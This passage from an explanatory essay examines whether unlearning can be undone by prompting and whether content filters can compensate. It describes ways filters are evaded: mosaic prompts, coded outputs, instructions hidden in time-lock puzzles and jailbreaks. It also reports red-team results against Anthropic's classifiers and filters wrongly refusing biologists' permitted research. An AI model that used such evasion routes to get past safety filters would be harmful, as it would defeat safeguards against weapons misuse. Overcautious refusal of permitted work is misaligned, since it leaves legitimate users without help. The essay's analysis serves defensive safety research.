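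None of these scores measure what happens when a user supplies the missing link, as in the velk example. A user who tells the model that Arthur is Ginny's father restores the chain, so cutting it helps against ununlearning only when the user doesn't know the link. Wang and colleagues' approach may happen to help here, since the facts a model holds with little confidence are probably often obscure.

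A direct test of derivation would give a filtered model a description that leaves out the answer and check whether the model can work it out. None of the three studies of deep unlearning includes such a test. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* has one small example, in which the prompt gave an author's first, middle and family names separately and the repaired RMU model combined them into the full name, a much easier task than working out a hazardous procedure from general chemistry.

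### Where the answer came from

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show how easily researchers can mistake supplied knowledge for leftover knowledge. They took a small model that had never undergone unlearning and placed the same text before every question in the WMDP biology test, which raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The model had no removed knowledge to recover, so the improvement could not be a sign of failed unlearning.

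Feng and colleagues suggest that the string itself carried information about the answers. They estimate that a string of 100 tokens, the word fragments that models process, can hold about 1,500 bits. In an earlier study that used such a string, recording the model's correct answers would have taken about 1,430 bits. These figures show that the answers could have fit in the string, but not that the string contained them.

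The string may have raised the score partly by nudging the model towards long options, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the same biology test. It may also have helped the model use biology it had already learned. Under any of these explanations, a higher score after prompting doesn't establish that an unlearned model kept what it was supposed to lose. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that tests of forgetting give the model as little new information as possible.

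This difficulty doesn't affect the ununlearning claim, which concerns what a model can do with a prompt, without assuming anything about what the model remembered. If a string of text really did teach a model answers that its parameters lacked, that would be ununlearning.

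## Can content filtering do what unlearning cannot?

If a prompt can restore what unlearning removed, a developer has to watch the prompts. Shumailov and colleagues call for "a continuous, active process of suppressing in-context attempts" to bring the knowledge back. They mean content filtering, which blocks some queries to a model and some of its responses. The filter can be a separate program or part of the model, and it runs while people use the model. The training-data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested happens before the model exists, so it cannot block what users type later.

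### How far the argument supports filtering

The argument shows that a developer who relies on unlearning to prevent certain uses also needs another safeguard, but not that this safeguard must be a filter. The developer could instead restrict who may use the model, or change how the model processes a whole topic, as circuit breaking does. This difference is easy to miss because, under the paper's definition, a filter can be part of the model, so almost anything inside the model that blocks a topic could count as a filter.

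There is still a good reason to consider filters, though the paper doesn't spell it out. Unlearning happens before anyone asks a question, so it has to deal with stripes, size and cats separately, and each of them has harmless uses. A filter can act when a user combines them, blocking "big, striped cat" while allowing questions about zebras and house cats. The overlap that makes unlearning fail in the toy example need not make a filter fail, provided the filter recognises the combination under whatever name the user gives it.

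That is a demanding condition, and the ununlearning argument doesn't show that filters can meet it. It also doesn't show that unlearning is useless. When a filter misses a dangerous request, a user who can't supply the relevant knowledge will get less from a model that lacks it too. O'Brien and colleagues think training-data filtering can help even when a model also has content filters, because those filters are unlikely to stop every attack. Shumailov and colleagues themselves conclude only that unlearning shouldn't be the sole means of enforcing a content policy.

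### The authors' doubts about filters

Shumailov and colleagues expect filtering to have limits too, and cite *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023). One of that paper's arguments uses Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science. The theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that caught every harmful program and passed every harmless one would be such a procedure, so it cannot exist. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem strictly applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program, and an imperfect filter can still be useful, as antivirus software is.

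Their argument about coded text does apply to real machines. Suppose that a harmful text is just as harmful when encoded, as long as the reader can decode it. For any set of permitted outputs and an equal number of forbidden ones, some code turns each forbidden output into a different permitted one, so any of those permitted outputs might be an encoded forbidden one. A filter that sees only the output and doesn't know which codes the user knows therefore has to forbid everything or permit everything.

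The proof is valid, but it sets a very demanding standard, since it requires a filter to forbid any text that some code could turn into something harmful. A code that turned a long, dangerous procedure into a birthday greeting would have to contain most of the procedure, so anyone who had the code would have little need for the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would usually have to rely on general-purpose codes. The model also needs instructions for using the code, and a filter on prompts might notice them, but the proof covers only filters on outputs.

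Missing context is a more serious difficulty for filters. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them outside the model. Each answer is permissible by itself, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time has nothing to block. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, which limits the danger, although the model may be able to explain that too. A developer could restrict the model to a list of approved inputs and outputs, but this would make it much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues prefer the approach used in computer security, where practitioners control access and monitor users to manage risks they cannot eliminate.

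Shumailov and colleagues also consider teaching a model explicitly that some knowledge is off limits. The advantage over deletion is that a model that knows what a tiger is may recognise one that a user calls a velk. But they doubt that this approach would withstand mosaic prompts, and it protects only against harmful uses that somebody foresaw. It is also unclear how the model should respond to a forbidden request, since a user who is refused a particular chemical recipe learns that it is worth pursuing.

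A filter's refusals can also show users which information is dangerous. They reveal less when the filter refuses many harmless requests too. A user learns almost nothing about which toxin matters from a filter that blocks all of toxicology, but could find out which ideas are dangerous by submitting them to a perfectly accurate one.

### A proof that some filters must fail

A later theory paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), is more specific about when filtering fails. It considers a filter that reads prompts, runs much faster than the model it protects, has no access to the model's parameters, and must let ordinary prompts through. The paper proves that for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the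 ordinary ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are easy to make but take a long computation to solve. The model in the proof has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't, so the model can read an instruction hidden from the filter.

Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters that read the model's answers as well, and it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies only when the harm is hard to judge from the answer, as in their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a plain recipe for a known weapon, but more on research whose dangers appear only later.

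These results show that such filters fail for at least one model, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may seem contrived. In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body that filters models it cannot inspect needs a method that works for all of them. That seems right for a regulator. They also observe that real filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard. Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters.

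A company that filters its own model is in a better position, because it can read the model's activations while the model runs. Once the model has uncovered a hidden instruction, its activations may show signs of it. The theorem about prompts doesn't cover a filter with that access.

### Filters in use

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published detailed figures on its filters, which are classifiers, AI systems trained to detect harmful text. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules and generates training examples from it. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

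According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased compute use by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. However, people had tried hardest to break a different version, a prototype that refused many harmless requests. Human testers spent thousands of hours on it, according to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*. The less restrictive version achieved similar protection on synthetic tests.

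*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The older system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and attackers found ways to make each text look harmless on its own. The new system reads the answer together with the prompt. A defence against ununlearning needs this because an answer about velks looks harmless without the definition given in the prompt.

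Reading both together took 50% more computation, so the researchers added initial checks that needed less. In the final system, the initial check was a probe, a simple formula that used activations the model had already computed to estimate whether an exchange was harmful. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combined the probe's score with the classifier's.

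Testers tried to make the protected models answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Requests refused in normal use |
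|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

This is strong protection, although the vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer systems. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but not decisive. No attack on the final system drew answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. But experts outside the main testing programme did find broadly effective attacks on the system with two successive classifiers, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

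The final system adds only about 1% to the computation required. It is less clear how much it reduces refusals. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for the older design, which would make the improvement much smaller. The 0.05% also includes any refusals of dangerous requests, so at most one in 2,000 requests is wrongly refused. But most requests presumably have nothing to do with weapons or dangerous biology, so scientists in the affected fields will meet refusals far more often. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

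Some attacks on the older system also made the model worse at science. One attack cut its accuracy on a test of expert-level questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. Ununlearning requires the model to reason well from a user's description, so a filter can help by forcing attackers into methods that impair reasoning. But the testers sought answers that an unprotected model could already give, so their results are only indirect evidence about users who supply knowledge that a model lacks.

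Filtering clearly limited legitimate users of a later model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that at launch, the system diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing, but the system still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not rely on Fable 5 for research.

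This is the zebra problem again. Scientists who develop live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril started from toxic components of snake venom. A filter can judge the combination of facts in a request, but here the same combination has good and bad uses. At least a developer can correct a filter fairly quickly. Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier over several weeks, without having to put knowledge back into the model.

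Such corrections can be urgent. The health-industry outlet HLTH (2026) reported that US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers described ways around its safeguards, and that Anthropic deployed an improved classifier as part of restoring access.

### What a filter has to recognise

Bogen and colleagues point out a limit that better engineering may not remove. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, and its developer probably trained it to do so on pictures of him. Even if the developer has removed the character from the image model, the system as a whole still contains him.

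How much this matters depends on why the developer wanted the knowledge removed. If a copyright holder objects to any use of the pictures in training, moving them from the model to the filter doesn't answer the objection. If the aim is to keep users from getting dangerous instructions, the filter's knowledge matters much less, because users see only whether it blocks a request. Recognising a dangerous activity also requires less knowledge than explaining how to carry it out.

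Removing knowledge from a model could also weaken the filter's probes, the part that needs the least compute, because they rely on the protected model's own activations. A model that has never learned any virology may process a dangerous virology document much as it would any other unfamiliar text, leaving the probe little to detect. This is conjecture, and a separate classifier trained on the subject might make up for the loss, but developers who want both safeguards should test them together.

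### Models that anyone can run

A content filter protects a system only while the operator keeps it on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, and if the filter is part of the model, they can try to remove it with further training. Shumailov and colleagues want developers to consider ununlearning when they release models openly, but content filtering, their main remedy, is weakest for those models.

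The strongest case for filtering training data comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models without documents on dual-use biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. Checking the documents took less than 1% of the training computation.

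O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP questions and related data, which are fairly harmless by design, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

For ununlearning, though, an attacker may need only a few documents and no further training, as the open-book test showed. Whoever runs an open-weight model also controls the prompt. Training-data filtering therefore makes such a model less useful to people who know little about the subject, but offers little protection against someone who already has the right papers.

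### Deciding who may use the knowledge

A company that runs its own model can also control access, as Glukhov and colleagues recommended in 2023. O'Brien and colleagues' proposed database for trusted users would amount to deliberate ununlearning, with the company deciding who benefits.

Developers have so far chosen instead to set different restrictions for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with identical parameters. The public gets Fable 5.1, with strict filters on biology and computer security, while vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with looser ones. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* likewise offers selected institutions a less restricted service, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

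With a shared model, anyone who gets past the filter can use all of the dangerous knowledge. With the database, that person would reach a model that had never learned the subject, though the company would still need a filter to stop people from pasting in their own documents. The database may also serve researchers less well. In the open-book test, models only had to find an answer in an abstract, while planning an experiment can depend on background that a specialist has picked up from thousands of papers.
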